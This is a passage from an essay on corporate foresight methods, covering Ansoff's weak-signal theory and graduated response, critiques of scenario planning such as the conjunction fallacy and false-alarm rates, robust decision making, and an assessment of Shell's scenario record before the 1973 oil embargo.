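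5. **Outcome concrete.** They can work out what the threat and the response will do to profits.

### Six responses

Ansoff distinguished three kinds of response and divided each into an external form, which concerns the firm's dealings with the outside world, and an internal one.

Awareness means watching the firm's surroundings more closely and finding out which of its own products and plants are vulnerable. Flexibility means being able to change course without great expense. Externally, a firm might spread its purchases and sales across several countries. Internally, it might hold more cash and buy equipment that can do more than one job. Direct action deals with the threat itself, internally by building up stocks or converting a plant, and externally by changing suppliers or leaving a market.

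A firm can start a response only when its managers know enough to carry it out. Spreading purchases, for example, requires some idea of which purchases are at risk. The table applies this rule to each stage.

| Response | Sense of threat | Source known | Threat concrete | Response concrete | Outcome concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External awareness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal awareness | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
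| Internal flexibility | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External flexibility | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal direct action | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| External direct action | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Managers who know only where a threat will come from can therefore at least start on four of the six responses. In practice, graduated response lets a firm act on a vague warning without betting heavily on it.

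Arnold thought the earliest stage was circular. Ansoff tells managers with a vague sense of threat to monitor the environment and analyse threats, but they presumably got that sense by monitoring the environment. Arnold has a point, since looking harder is a modest response to a signal, but it is still a sensible one when the information is poor.

### An oil embargo, stage by stage

Events from the years before the October 1973 embargo can show how the plastics maker would move through all five stages. The company and its figures are invented.

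In 1970 the company's managers feel that cheap energy may not last. The trouble could come from new pollution laws, shrinking reserves or politics. They ask someone to read more widely than the trade press, and they list the products that use the most oil.

In 1971 the Teheran Agreement shows them that the governments of the oil-producing countries are a likely source of trouble, but they still don't know whether to expect higher taxes, nationalisation or a cut in supply. They work out how much of their oil comes from each country. When a boiler wears out, they replace it with one that burns either oil or gas. They also shorten their sales contracts so that they can pass on a price increase sooner.

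In February 1972 they read Sheikh Yamani's remark that oil is worth more in the ground than money is in the bank. After an analyst shows them that several producers have good reason to pump less, they expect oil to be scarce and expensive around 1975. They rent storage tanks, pay an engineer to design the conversion to gas, and begin talks with a gas supplier.

By early 1973 they have a programme with a budget and a timetable. They can convert the main plant, sign the gas contract and drop their least profitable plastic. They don't know whether this will pay, because that depends on the future price of oil. When the embargo begins in October, they can calculate the outcome with some confidence. A competitor that waited for information this good is only now asking an engineer for a design.

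The embargo came about two years before the date these managers, and Shell's planners in 1972, had in mind. It was also triggered by a war, which an analysis of the producers' finances would not have predicted. Graduated response copes with such errors better than a plan tied to a single date, since storage tanks and dual-fuel boilers are useful whenever the shock comes and whatever causes it. The conversion is more sensitive to timing. If the managers had put off building until 1974, they would have faced the embargo with only a design and a draft contract.

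### What early action is worth

The design and contract would still have been worth having. Suppose the 18 months for the conversion consist of nine months of studies, design and negotiation, followed by nine months of building, and that the company loses $1 million for every month it has to run on scarce oil. If it starts from nothing on the day of the embargo, it loses $18 million. If the paperwork is ready, it loses $9 million. If the paperwork costs $0.5 million and would be wasted without an embargo, it is worth doing whenever

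*p* × $9 million > $0.5 million,

where *p* is the probability of an embargo. The answer is any *p* above about 5.6%, or one in 18. The managers don't need a precise forecast to decide. They only have to judge whether the chance is clearly higher than that.

By the same calculation, a firm that prepares in this way for twenty threats, only one of which turns out to be real, spends $10 million to save $9 million. How well graduated response works therefore depends on the rate of false alarms, which Ansoff did not estimate. Arnold pointed out that Ansoff also did not examine what flexibility costs a firm, or explain how managers can tell in advance how much time they have between a signal and the event. Managers would have to guess these figures to do the calculation.

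### Strategic issue management

A firm can notice a threat early and still be slow to respond. If its managers review strategy only every October, they won't discuss a threat spotted in November until eleven months later. According to Arnold, Ansoff thought new information could seldom interrupt or change these planning "rituals".

His remedy was strategic issue management, which runs alongside the annual plan all year. An issue, in this sense, is a coming development inside or outside the firm that could strongly affect whether it meets its objectives. A small staff keeps an up-to-date list of issues and estimates how large and how urgent each one is. Senior managers, who need the authority to spend money without waiting for the next budget, then sort them:

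- They act immediately on urgent issues with large effects, usually by setting up a project team that cuts across departments.
- They leave important issues that can wait a few months to the next planning round.
- They keep watching issues that could become important but are still distant or unclear.
- They drop false alarms and minor matters.

Ansoff adopted a matrix from the consultancy Eurequip to analyse how trends affect the firm's strengths and weaknesses. Puyt and colleagues quote his warning that this analysis takes a lot of time and is best kept for issues of medium or high impact.

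In *Strategic issue management*, Ansoff (1980) described two versions of the system. The strong-signal version takes up an issue only when managers can describe it and estimate its effects. The weak-signal version also takes up vague issues and uses the stages of knowledge to decide how far to go with each. He compared both with periodic planning and proposed criteria for choosing among the three.

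The choice depends largely on time. If threats develop over many years, the annual plan is enough. If they develop faster, but the firm still has time to respond once it has precise information, it can use the strong-signal version. The plastics maker needs 18 months to respond and gets only six months' precise warning, so it needs the weak-signal version. This version also takes the most management time, because managers have to discuss many possible threats that never materialize.

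Arnold also complained that the 1976 paper he worked from had nothing about fitting the method into a firm's existing planning. The 1980 article covers part of this gap. Arnold did like Ansoff's proposal to divide a firm's surroundings into areas of business, resources and influence, which gives staff some idea of where to look.

Managers have used the routine outside industry. *Strategic issue management as change catalyst* describes how managers at an Australian healthcare organisation identified, ranked and dealt with strategic issues in eight steps. The case shows that an organisation can run the system, but it includes no comparable organisation, so it cannot show whether this one did better as a result.

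### How turbulent is the firm's environment?

Ansoff thought only some firms needed to look for weak signals, because in a stable environment it would waste money. According to *Strategy, Seriously*, Thinkers50's profile of him, the first principle of his strategic success paradigm is that no formula for success suits all firms. His five levels of turbulence are meant to show a firm which approach it needs.

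| Level | Name | What managers face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetitive | The same events come round again |
| 2 | Expanding | Steady growth, which they can forecast by extrapolation |
| 3 | Changing | Faster change, still largely predictable |
| 4 | Discontinuous | Breaks with the past, which they can foresee only in part |
| 5 | Surpriseful | New kinds of events, which develop faster than the firm can respond |

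Helm-Stevens, Kipley and Skalnik (2022) write in *Ansoff's Strategic Turbulence Model* that marketing becomes critical to a firm's success at the third level of turbulence. Weak signals start to matter at the fourth, where information precise enough for a normal plan tends to come too late.

A firm has to decide which level it is on before the surprise, which is harder than the table suggests. In 1970, after decades of steady growth, an oil executive using this scale could reasonably have chosen level 2, for which Ansoff advised extrapolation. Ansoff wanted managers to rate both the turbulence they had already seen and the turbulence they expected over the next few years. That is sound advice, but it requires them to forecast discontinuities to find out whether they need a method for detecting them. The paper *Entropy* applied the scale to various situations, found that it missed certain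 strategic surprises, and proposed a new measure.

### Three filters

Even a firm that looks for weak signals can fail to act on them. Ansoff described three filters between an outside event and the firm's decision. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explain these filters in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*.

The surveillance filter consists of the methods a firm uses to collect information. An oil company that tracks demand for petrol but not the budgets of Kuwait and Abu Dhabi will miss a signal in those budgets. The mentality filter is close to what Wack called a mental model. Managers who have seen demand rise every year for two decades may take Sheikh Yamani's remark for a bargaining move.

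The power filter works after someone has understood the signal. Managers who would become less important because of the change may ignore the information or delay it. When Shell's planners told the managers in refining, shipping and sales that they would soon be in a low-growth industry, those managers had an obvious motive for doubting it. Wack focused mostly on mental models. Ansoff adds that some managers may resist a warning because they understand it.

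Ilmola and Kuusi note that people in one firm can have very different mentality filters. They draw on research by Debackere and Rappa into how new technologies emerge. A few champions respond to the early signs, meet severe criticism and struggle to find money. Some carry on without their managers' full knowledge, which Debackere and Rappa call bootlegging. If the idea succeeds, opinion in the field changes quickly, and the firms that tolerated the bootleggers are in the strongest position. This account covers only the successes, however, and a firm that tolerated every enthusiast would also pay for many ideas that failed.

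The two researchers also distinguish a filter's width (how many kinds of signal it lets through) from its depth (how thoroughly people then analyse them). They expected an open question to produce a wider range of signals. They also expected group discussion to deepen the analysis but narrow the range, because people work towards a shared interpretation and lose the odd observations. If they are right, workshops are better suited to interpreting signals than to collecting them.

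### What counts as a weak signal

Holopainen and Toivonen (2012) say in *Weak signals* that Ansoff's concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Later writers supplied several. Sheikh Yamani's remark of February 1972, printed in a trade newsletter, shows how much these definitions differ.

For Ansoff, a weak signal is a piece of information. By his definition, the remark was a weak signal as soon as the newsletter came out, because it imprecisely indicated a threat to oil buyers. *Seeing the Futures in Weak Signals* (Saul, 2006) similarly describes weak signals as ambiguous information hidden in noise. Paul Schoemaker and George Day, who have written about the "peripheral vision" of companies, also treat a weak signal as information that looks like random background noise until someone connects it with other information or sees it through a different frame.

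Other writers use "weak signal" to mean the change itself at an early stage. Ilmola and Kuusi adopt Godet's definition, in which a weak signal is a factor of change that people can hardly perceive now but that will become a strong trend. By this definition, the remark qualifies only because Saudi Arabia and its neighbours did later hold back oil. If they had pumped 20 million barrels a day, it would never have been a weak signal, however worrying it looked in 1972. *What is a weak signal*, by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, also uses the term for something that is not yet significant and needs time to mature. It distinguishes weak signals from wild cards and black swans, which are sudden events that weak signals may have preceded. *Building Hyper-Awareness* (2023), an article in California Management Review, which also published Ansoff's 1975 paper, more cautiously describes weak external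 signals as early symptoms of *possible* changes.

Several researchers include the observer in their accounts of weak signals. Hiltunen (2010), in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*, replaces the single term with a "future sign" that has three dimensions: how visible the signals are, how far the underlying issue has developed, and how the receiver interprets them. Yamani's remark would be a weak sign to a plastics maker in Germany and a very strong one to an official in the Saudi oil ministry. Rossel (2009), in *Weak signals as a flexible framing space for enhanced management and decision-making*, treats the weak signal as a metaphor and is interested in how analysts frame what they see. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, object to the common picture of a signal that grows in a straight line from embryo to trend, because it leaves out the observer's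 position.

The term has also changed in practical use. Nikander's dissertation *Early warnings* applied Ansoff's theory to project management, where the aim is to get advance information about problems. Ansoff was just as interested in opportunities, but Haji Kazemi and colleagues note that early warnings usually concern something bad.

Holopainen and Toivonen think this literature has deepened the concept, and they are probably right when it comes to understanding how people notice change. Hiltunen's dimensions explain why two competent managers can disagree about whether the same newsletter contains a warning. But the variety of definitions is a serious problem for testing the method. Suppose a scanning team records 100 signals in 2020, and by 2025 eight of them have led to something important. If a weak signal is a piece of information, the team was right 8% of the time. If it is the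 start of a real trend, only those eight were weak signals, and the team's record is perfect by definition. If it depends on the observer, there may be no agreed list to count.

In 1981 Arnold noticed that Ansoff illustrated his responses with historical examples. He suggested that weak signals may just be the pieces of information that people can identify as weak signals afterwards, in which case they belong to a "late-warning system". Ansoff's own wording leaves it unclear whether a weak signal can prove false. An "indication" can be mistaken, but he went on to say that the threats and opportunities would "undoubtedly" arise. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a team to record its signals before the outcome and then counting the failures as well as the successes. Few writers on weak signals have done this, and the existing tests of scanning have to be read with their definitions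 in mind.

### What the method claims

Puyt and colleagues, who admire Ansoff, remark that a tool without clear instructions or evidence of effectiveness is "basically useless". Ansoff and his followers make these claims for his:

- Most discontinuities send out signs before they arrive, so a firm can in principle anticipate them. Ansoff qualified this himself when he wrote that even the best advance effort does not make a firm immune to surprise.
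- A firm that scans widely, and stops its own filters from blocking what it finds, will learn of threats and opportunities earlier than one that relies on forecasts.
- Managers can do useful and affordable things on vague information, and these shorten the time the firm needs once the information becomes precise.
- A list of issues that senior managers can act on at any time produces faster responses than an annual plan.
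- The more turbulent the environment, the more a firm gains from all this. Ansoff and his students tested his wider theory of turbulence and profit in surveys of company performance.
- Firms that have prepared in this way recover better from the surprises they fail to anticipate. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), a recent article on his legacy, puts readiness to detect and respond to change at the centre of his work, ahead of any ability to predict it.

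## Arguments about whether the methods can work

Wack and Ansoff promised preparation rather than accurate predictions, which makes their methods hard to refute. Suppose the ferry company writes its four scenarios about a bridge and a fuel tax, and then the island's only large employer closes. The planners can fairly say that scenarios are not predictions. But if the bridge opens, they will probably point out that they had a scenario about it. Counting successes while excusing failures in this way will give a method a good reputation whether or not it works.

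### What would count as failure

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (*California Management Review*, 2005) gives a typical statement of the Shell position, that scenarios are not projections, predictions or preferences. Even planners who accept this make some claims that events can contradict. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright (2010) put the chance that any one detailed scenario will come true at practically nil, but say that planners can construct a set that marks the bounds of what might happen. Such a set fails if the future falls outside those bounds. Their example is a set of scenarios for the British economy with growth ranging from −2% to +5%. British output fell by about 10% in 2020, which is outside that range.

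Scenario consultants also admit to failures. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful project with an unsuccessful one, so they must judge success by some standard other than prediction. A review by the European Environment Agency found only limited research on what scenarios achieve. That research suggests they can make decisions more robust, improve an organisation's performance and help individuals learn, but that they help less when they identify a threat nobody can do anything about. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. Most of what advocates of scenarios and weak signals promise can be reduced to five testable claims.

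| Claim | How to test it | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Better-calibrated judgement | Compare people's probabilities and ranges with what happens, with and without the method | Their ranges contain the truth no more often than before |
| Changed decisions | Record what managers intend to do before the exercise and what they do afterwards | Their plans stay the same, or change just as much after an ordinary meeting |
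| More flexible plans | Compare what it costs to change course | Users pay as much as other firms to reverse a decision |
| Earlier warning | Record signals in advance, then count the hits, misses and false alarms | Users notice changes no sooner, or only because they flag everything |
| Better results | Compare the profits or survival of similar organisations | Users do no better once researchers allow for size and wealth |

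A study can confirm one of these claims without confirming the next. Managers may change their decisions for the worse, or get an early warning and ignore it. Better results matter most but are the hardest to measure, because luck affects them so much. A firm that sensibly insures against a flood that never comes ends up poorer than its uninsured neighbour. Researchers therefore need to study many firms or decisions, and it helps to know whether there is good reason to expect the methods to work.

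### Stories that feel likelier than they are

A scenario can never be more probable than one of its own parts. Whenever the government builds a bridge to the island and also doubles the fuel tax, it builds a bridge, so

P(bridge and tax) ≤ P(bridge).

People who judge the detailed story more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in a 1983 paper, for which they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two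 events together. The estimate more than tripled, although the added detail should have lowered it.

This error seems to come largely from causal links. In another test, students read about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people estimate how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the two together. Scenario planners deliberately link events by cause and effect to make a story plausible. Yet if a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

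Stories can also hide the chance of failure. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, will fail about 40% of the time, but a story in which the whole plan succeeds sounds more likely than a story in which any particular step fails.

The essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to watch for the word "and", and to divide the probability by at least four when it joins two whole details. This general rule is too crude, because the right discount depends on the detail. A Russian invasion of Poland was unlikely on its own, so adding it to a forecast should have lowered the estimate a lot. But if almost every large fall in oil consumption comes with a jump in price, adding the jump should hardly lower the estimate.

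Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help to set limits on a probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, which Shell's planners never intended. But a manager who has spent two days on a vivid story will form some sense of how likely it is, even if nobody asks for an estimate.

Schoemaker accepted in 1993 that scenarios exploit the conjunction fallacy, but argued that this makes them psychologically useful because it can counteract another bias, the overconfidence that leads managers to consider too narrow a range of outcomes. For example, a manager might give a doubling of the oil price a 1% chance when the evidence supports 10%. If a good story raises the manager's estimate to 3%, it is still too low but closer to 10%.

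This ingenious defence works only if the manager's initial estimate was too low. If the manager started at 1% and the evidence supports 1%, the same story makes the estimate wrong. Planners therefore have to know which possibilities their managers neglect, and to worry about what their three or four stories leave out. According to *Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios*, which gives the decision analysts' side, people who focus on a few causal stories greatly overestimate the probability of the scenarios that come to mind and underestimate the chance that an event will happen in some other way. Only experiments can show whether these biases cancel out. In a note to his MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schoemaker himself reported that people who have to give reasons for extreme outcomes may narrow their ranges because they don't find the reasons believable.

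### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

If vivid stories distort managers' sense of the odds, planners could state the odds of each scenario. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recalls that Ian Wilson's team at General Electric did this in the early 1970s for four scenarios about the American consumer market. Wilson gave up the practice after he joined the consultancy SRI International and worked closely with Shell's planners. Planners at Shell, SRI and Global Business Network have opposed it ever since.

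They worry mainly that managers will plan for the scenario with the highest number and forget the others, although the least likely one may be the most dangerous. They also think that a number looks more precise than the judgement behind it and distracts from the story. Napier Collyns remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". In their experience, teams can agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Researchers at RAND similarly argue that in public disputes, such as the one over climate policy, each side has a motive to choose the probabilities that favour its own position.

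Millett worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, at the research institute Battelle and later at his own firm. He found that managers do not treat scenarios equally anyway. They prefer the ones they find interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. When managers have to give a probability, they also have to explain it, and colleagues can challenge the assumptions behind it.

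Battelle's analysts divided a topic into as many as 24 trends or issues, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts estimated the probability of every outcome and how much it would raise or lower the chances of the outcomes of other issues. A computer program used these estimates to work out which outcomes would occur together, and sorted the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. With 24 issues and three outcomes each, experts would have to judge 72 × 69 = 4,968 of these effects to fill in the whole table. Most firms preferred a grid with four cells, probably because it took much less work.

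Planners who tell managers to treat four scenarios as equally likely have not avoided probabilities, because they have given each scenario 25%. Suppose the ferry company would gain $40 million from two new ships if there is no bridge, and lose $60 million if there is one. Two of its four scenarios include a bridge, so a manager who weights them equally expects to lose money:

0.5 × $40 million − 0.5 × $60 million = −$10 million.

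A manager who puts the chance of a bridge at 10% expects to gain $30 million from ordering two ships. The order would break even at a probability of 40%. If some members of the team think the chance is 5% and others 25%, they can stop arguing, because both figures favour ordering the ships. If the estimates are 25% and 60%, the team knows what it needs to research. The difficulty of agreeing on numbers is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, since a team often only needs to agree on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Shell's planners are still right that an unlikely scenario can matter most. If a loss of $60 million would bankrupt the company, its directors might reasonably refuse to order two ships even at 10%.

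A more serious objection is that the probabilities may be worthless. Goodwin and Wright cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that probability theory does not apply to single events. They add that experts can't learn to judge rare events because they get so little feedback. American weather forecasters became good at giving probabilities by making many forecasts and learning how each turned out, whereas the political experts in Philip Tetlock's large study did badly. *Cynefin* (2017), an article on uncertainty and scenarios, finds researchers still divided between Knight's followers and Bayesians. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in, and would clear up any other uncertainty by discussing what people mean.

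Millett would use probabilities when a team has enough time and money and is comfortable with them, and when the company's managers like numbers. These conditions mostly concern whether managers will accept the probabilities, but planners should also ask what evidence supports them. Planners can partly satisfy both sides by giving the whole story no probability and estimating the chances of a few definite events in it, such as the government paying for a seabed survey within three years. Those estimates are forecasts that someone can score later. In *Scenarios and Forecasts*, Goodwin (2019) also argues for combining the two approaches.

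### Signals that are clear only afterwards

Ansoff's method depends on people recognising a signal before the event, which is much harder than recognising it later. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* examines the warnings that American officials received before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. An article from History News Network, which applies her work to the attacks of September 2001, notes that other warnings concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the first two, but not Panama. Wohlstetter observed that it is "much easier after the event" to separate the relevant signals from the irrelevant ones. An officer in November 1941 could not dismiss the warnings about Panama as noise in the way that an investigator who knows the fleet sailed to Hawaii can.

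Business examples have the same weakness. Silberzahn and Jones illustrate the case for monitoring weak signals with Nokia, which spent time with the most advanced consumers in the early 1990s and realised that the mobile phone was becoming a fashion item. The example doesn't show how many other changes in taste Nokia's staff noticed that came to nothing. In 1985, Wack quoted Sheikh Yamani's remark about leaving oil in the ground, but by then Wack already knew about the embargo.

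A simple calculation shows how bad the problem can be. Suppose a skilled scanning team examines 1,000 signals, of which 1% precede a real break. The team flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedes a real break | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Leads to nothing | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flags are right, or about 7.5%. False alarms outnumber hits because far more signals lead to nothing than precede a break. Catching every real break would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 14%. After a break, an investigator will probably find that the team had flagged it, and may conclude that management ignored a clear warning, because the 99 false alarms are easy to forget.

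### Why a poor warning can still be worth acting on

A flag that is wrong more than nine times out of ten can still be useful if the response is cheap. A firm should act when

cost of acting < probability of a real break × loss avoided.

The plastics maker's paperwork would cost $0.5 million and save $9 million in an embargo, so it is worth doing if the probability of an embargo is above about 5.6%. One flag is therefore enough to justify the paperwork. If all 107 flags concerned threats of this size, the company would spend $53.5 million on preparations and avoid eight losses of $9 million, or $72 million in total. If preparations cost $0.7 million per flag, it would spend $74.9 million and lose money.

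Suppose that building the gas conversion early would cost $3 million and avoid the remaining $9 million of losses in an embargo. One flag would not justify building it. But suppose a second team checks the 107 flagged signals, with the same rates of success and error. On average, it will confirm 6.4 of the 8 real signals and 9.9 of the 99 false ones, so a signal that passes both checks has a 39% chance of being real. Building would then avoid about $3.5 million of losses on average, more than its cost. This is Ansoff's graduated response, derived from expected values. The calculation assumes that the two teams make independent mistakes. If they read the same newsletters and share the same mental model, the second check will add much less information.

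In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that one cause of surprise is that people wait to act until they are sure the moment has come, and by then it has usually passed (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A rule based on cost and probability lets people act without being sure.

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied such a rule to Pearl Harbor. They built a model of where the Japanese aircraft carriers might be going and updated it for every half-day of radio silence after 26 November 1941. American naval intelligence had taken the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. In the model, Manila Bay was a far more likely target than Hawaii, and even on 6 December the chance of an attack on Hawaii within a week was only 2.5%. But they assumed that a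 successful surprise attack would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, which made it best to issue an alert for Hawaii on 2 December.

They admit that they had no documents to support their cost figures. This matters less than it might, because an alert that prevented the loss would have been worthwhile even at 500 times the assumed cost. That calculation uses their model's estimate on 5 December of a 0.5% chance of an attack within four days. A bigger problem is that they built the model knowing what had happened. They also point out that such a system can only warn of crises its users have already imagined.

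In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire propose using scenarios to help scanners pick out the important weak signals. A scanner who has read a scenario in which producers limit their output has a reason to notice Sheikh Yamani's remark. This could reduce false alarms, but a scanner who looks only for signs of the existing scenarios may overlook an event that none of them includes.

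### Events that nobody has imagined

Goodwin and Wright compared eight approaches to anticipating rare events, including statistical forecasting, expert judgement, the Delphi technique, prediction markets (in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) and scenario planning. They found fundamental weaknesses in all of them. Statistical methods need many similar past events, but rare events have few or none. Experts tend to see a problem through the habits of their own profession. Prediction markets cannot cover events that nobody has thought of.

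Goodwin and Wright's example for scenario planning comes from a workshop that one of them ran for the mortgage business of a large European bank. The directors chose two groups of issues as the most important and most uncertain: whether borrowers with interest-only mortgages could repay their loans, and the future of mortgage brokers. The directors showed no awareness of anything that could lead to the American sub-prime crisis, which was only months away, and the bank was considering lending more to sub-prime borrowers. This is a single case, but it is informative because the consultants had no motive to publicise it. No outsiders took part in the workshop. Scenario planners often recommend inviting "remarkable people" from outside who disagree with the managers, but Goodwin and Wright say nobody knows whether this would have helped.

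Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (2009) sets out principles for improving the scenario method and suggests several ways to widen a team's imagination. One is to work backwards from the organisation's objectives. Managers imagine the worst and best possible results for each objective and ask what could cause them. The bank's directors might have started from the loss of half its capital in a year. They could then have thought of a wave of mortgage defaults without foreseeing how the trouble would begin in America. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) similarly urges planners to consider unlikely events with large effects.

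Another remedy is organised disagreement, in which one group attacks the scenarios another has written. Goodwin and Wright cite research showing that genuine dissenters prompt a better search for information than people who pretend to disagree, though colleagues tend to dislike the genuine dissenters. None of these remedies guarantees that the scenarios will include the event that eventually happens.

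### Running thousands of futures

Robust decision making takes some of the work of imagining futures away from the workshop. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable different outcomes are, or how to value them. They saw two main weaknesses in scenario planning. Any choice of three or four scenarios is arbitrary, and planners have no systematic way to compare policies across them. Their method works roughly like this:

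1. Analysts list the uncertainties, the possible policies, the relationships between them and several measures of success.
2. They use a computer model to calculate how each policy would perform in a large number of futures.
3. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, by most of the measures.
4. They search for the futures in which this policy does badly.
5. They revise it, often by planning later adjustments, and test it again.
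6. They ask people to invent surprises, and add these to the model.
7. They tell the decision makers which futures the policy still doesn't cover, so that they know what they are betting against.

The RAND team demonstrated this on global sustainable development. After rejecting several policies, it arrived at one that set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusted its measures each year to reach them, within limits on cost. This policy did well across a wide range of futures, judged by four sets of values. The team presented the work as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

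Researchers call the search in step 4 scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to reducing stress among people in Copenhagen. In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, Lempert (2012) proposes that a scenario should concisely summarize the conditions in which a policy fails. Wack's planners started with the world outside the company and then asked what it meant for strategy, whereas Lempert starts with a proposed policy and looks for the futures that would defeat it. People can then ask last whether those futures are likely enough to worry about, much as the ferry company only had to ask whether the chance of a bridge was above 40%.

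This is a good answer to the charge that a few scenarios are arbitrary. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, compared with the four in a grid. But all of them come from the same model. If the European bank had built a model in which American mortgage defaults could not affect its funding, it could have run ten million futures without finding the crisis. The RAND team concedes that no finite model can contain everything that might happen. The surprises the team invents help, but inventing them again depends on human imagination.

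An organisation can still protect itself against events that neither the workshop nor the model anticipates, using measures that don't depend on knowing the cause. Goodwin and Wright recommend flexibility, diversification, insurance and spare capacity. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, likewise argues that robust design and contingency planning are useful against unknown dangers because they don't require precise forecasts. This is close to Ansoff's advice to become more flexible before the threat is clear. A bank that holds extra capital is better able to survive a mortgage crisis, a pandemic or a fraud, whether or not anyone predicted it. But it earns less in ordinary years, and without some estimate of how often disasters happen, its directors can't calculate how much extra capital is enough.

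## Shell's record and other company histories

Most people who recommend scenario planning tell the story of Shell. The editors of Harvard Business Review summarized it in 1985, in their introduction to the first of Wack's two articles. They wrote that Shell's management was prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing, and that in 1981, when other companies stockpiled oil after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war, Shell sold its excess before a glut brought prices down. Wack was more modest about the first success, and he did not mention the second in that article.

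### What the planners wrote before the embargo

Jefferson became Shell's chief economist and joined its scenario team in January 1974, during the oil embargo. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) quotes Shell's internal scenario books, often with page numbers, so this part of his account is easier to check than most veterans' memories.

In January 1971, according to Jefferson, Shell's planners apparently could not conceive of an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. By January 1973 they had changed their minds, and the A scenarios in that month's scenario book put the disruption before 1980. The highest price in the book was $6.15, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario. The actual price reached $13 by 1975, according to Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business.

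The planners therefore got the direction right and the period roughly right, in writing, beforehand. The highest price they gave was less than half of what Shell soon faced. Kleiner says they were warning of $10 oil in 1972 and early 1973, which is hard to reconcile with the January book, although they may have used higher figures in conversation.

Whether Shell was prepared depends on what its managers did with the warning. Shell first asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with the muddling-through scenario as a check. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. His estimate is good evidence against the simple story that the scenarios prepared Shell, because he had good reason to report a higher number. But he did not explain what he counted as a decision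 centre or how he knew which ones were acting, so the figure is only an informed impression.

Wack thought the redesigned scenarios of 1973 worked much better, but managers had little time to use them. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell issued two more scenarios, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months after the January set, which would be October, when the embargo began. Even if these came out a few months earlier, as another passage in their article suggests, managers had far less than the five years or so that Shell needed for a new facility. They could have cancelled or postponed projects before the crisis but not rebuilt the company.

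"The rapids", the phrase that Wack said everyone at Shell understood, may also have come later than he implied. Jefferson says that the planners introduced it in their book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reproduces a river drawing from that book. If Jefferson is right, some of the shared understanding that Wack described developed during the crisis. It would still have been useful, since managers had years of turbulence ahead of them, but it could not have prepared them before the crisis began.

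Wack and Jefferson also differ about the recession. Wack credited the planners' simulations with preparing Shell for a worse slump. But Jefferson thought the growth and inflation estimates in circulation when he arrived were too optimistic, and he says the crisis hit harder than Shell's operating companies had anticipated. Both could be right if Shell would have been even more optimistic without the simulations, but nobody can check that.

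### Decisions that people trace to the scenarios

| Decision | Who reports it | Link to scenarios | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying half of Gulf General Atomic, 1973 | Jefferson | A 1971 scenario with more coal and nuclear energy | Gulf bought the share back in 1981 |
| Giving operating companies more independence | Wack | Planners expected the shock to affect each country differently | Shell adjusted faster to later turbulence |
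| Doubting the recovery in chemicals, about 1975 | Jefferson | Medium-term scenarios supported his argument | No figures |
| Not expanding oil refining in Europe, 1981 | Jefferson | The "Hard Times" scenario | No figures |
| Selling excess oil, 1981 | Editors of Harvard Business Review | None named | Prices later collapsed |

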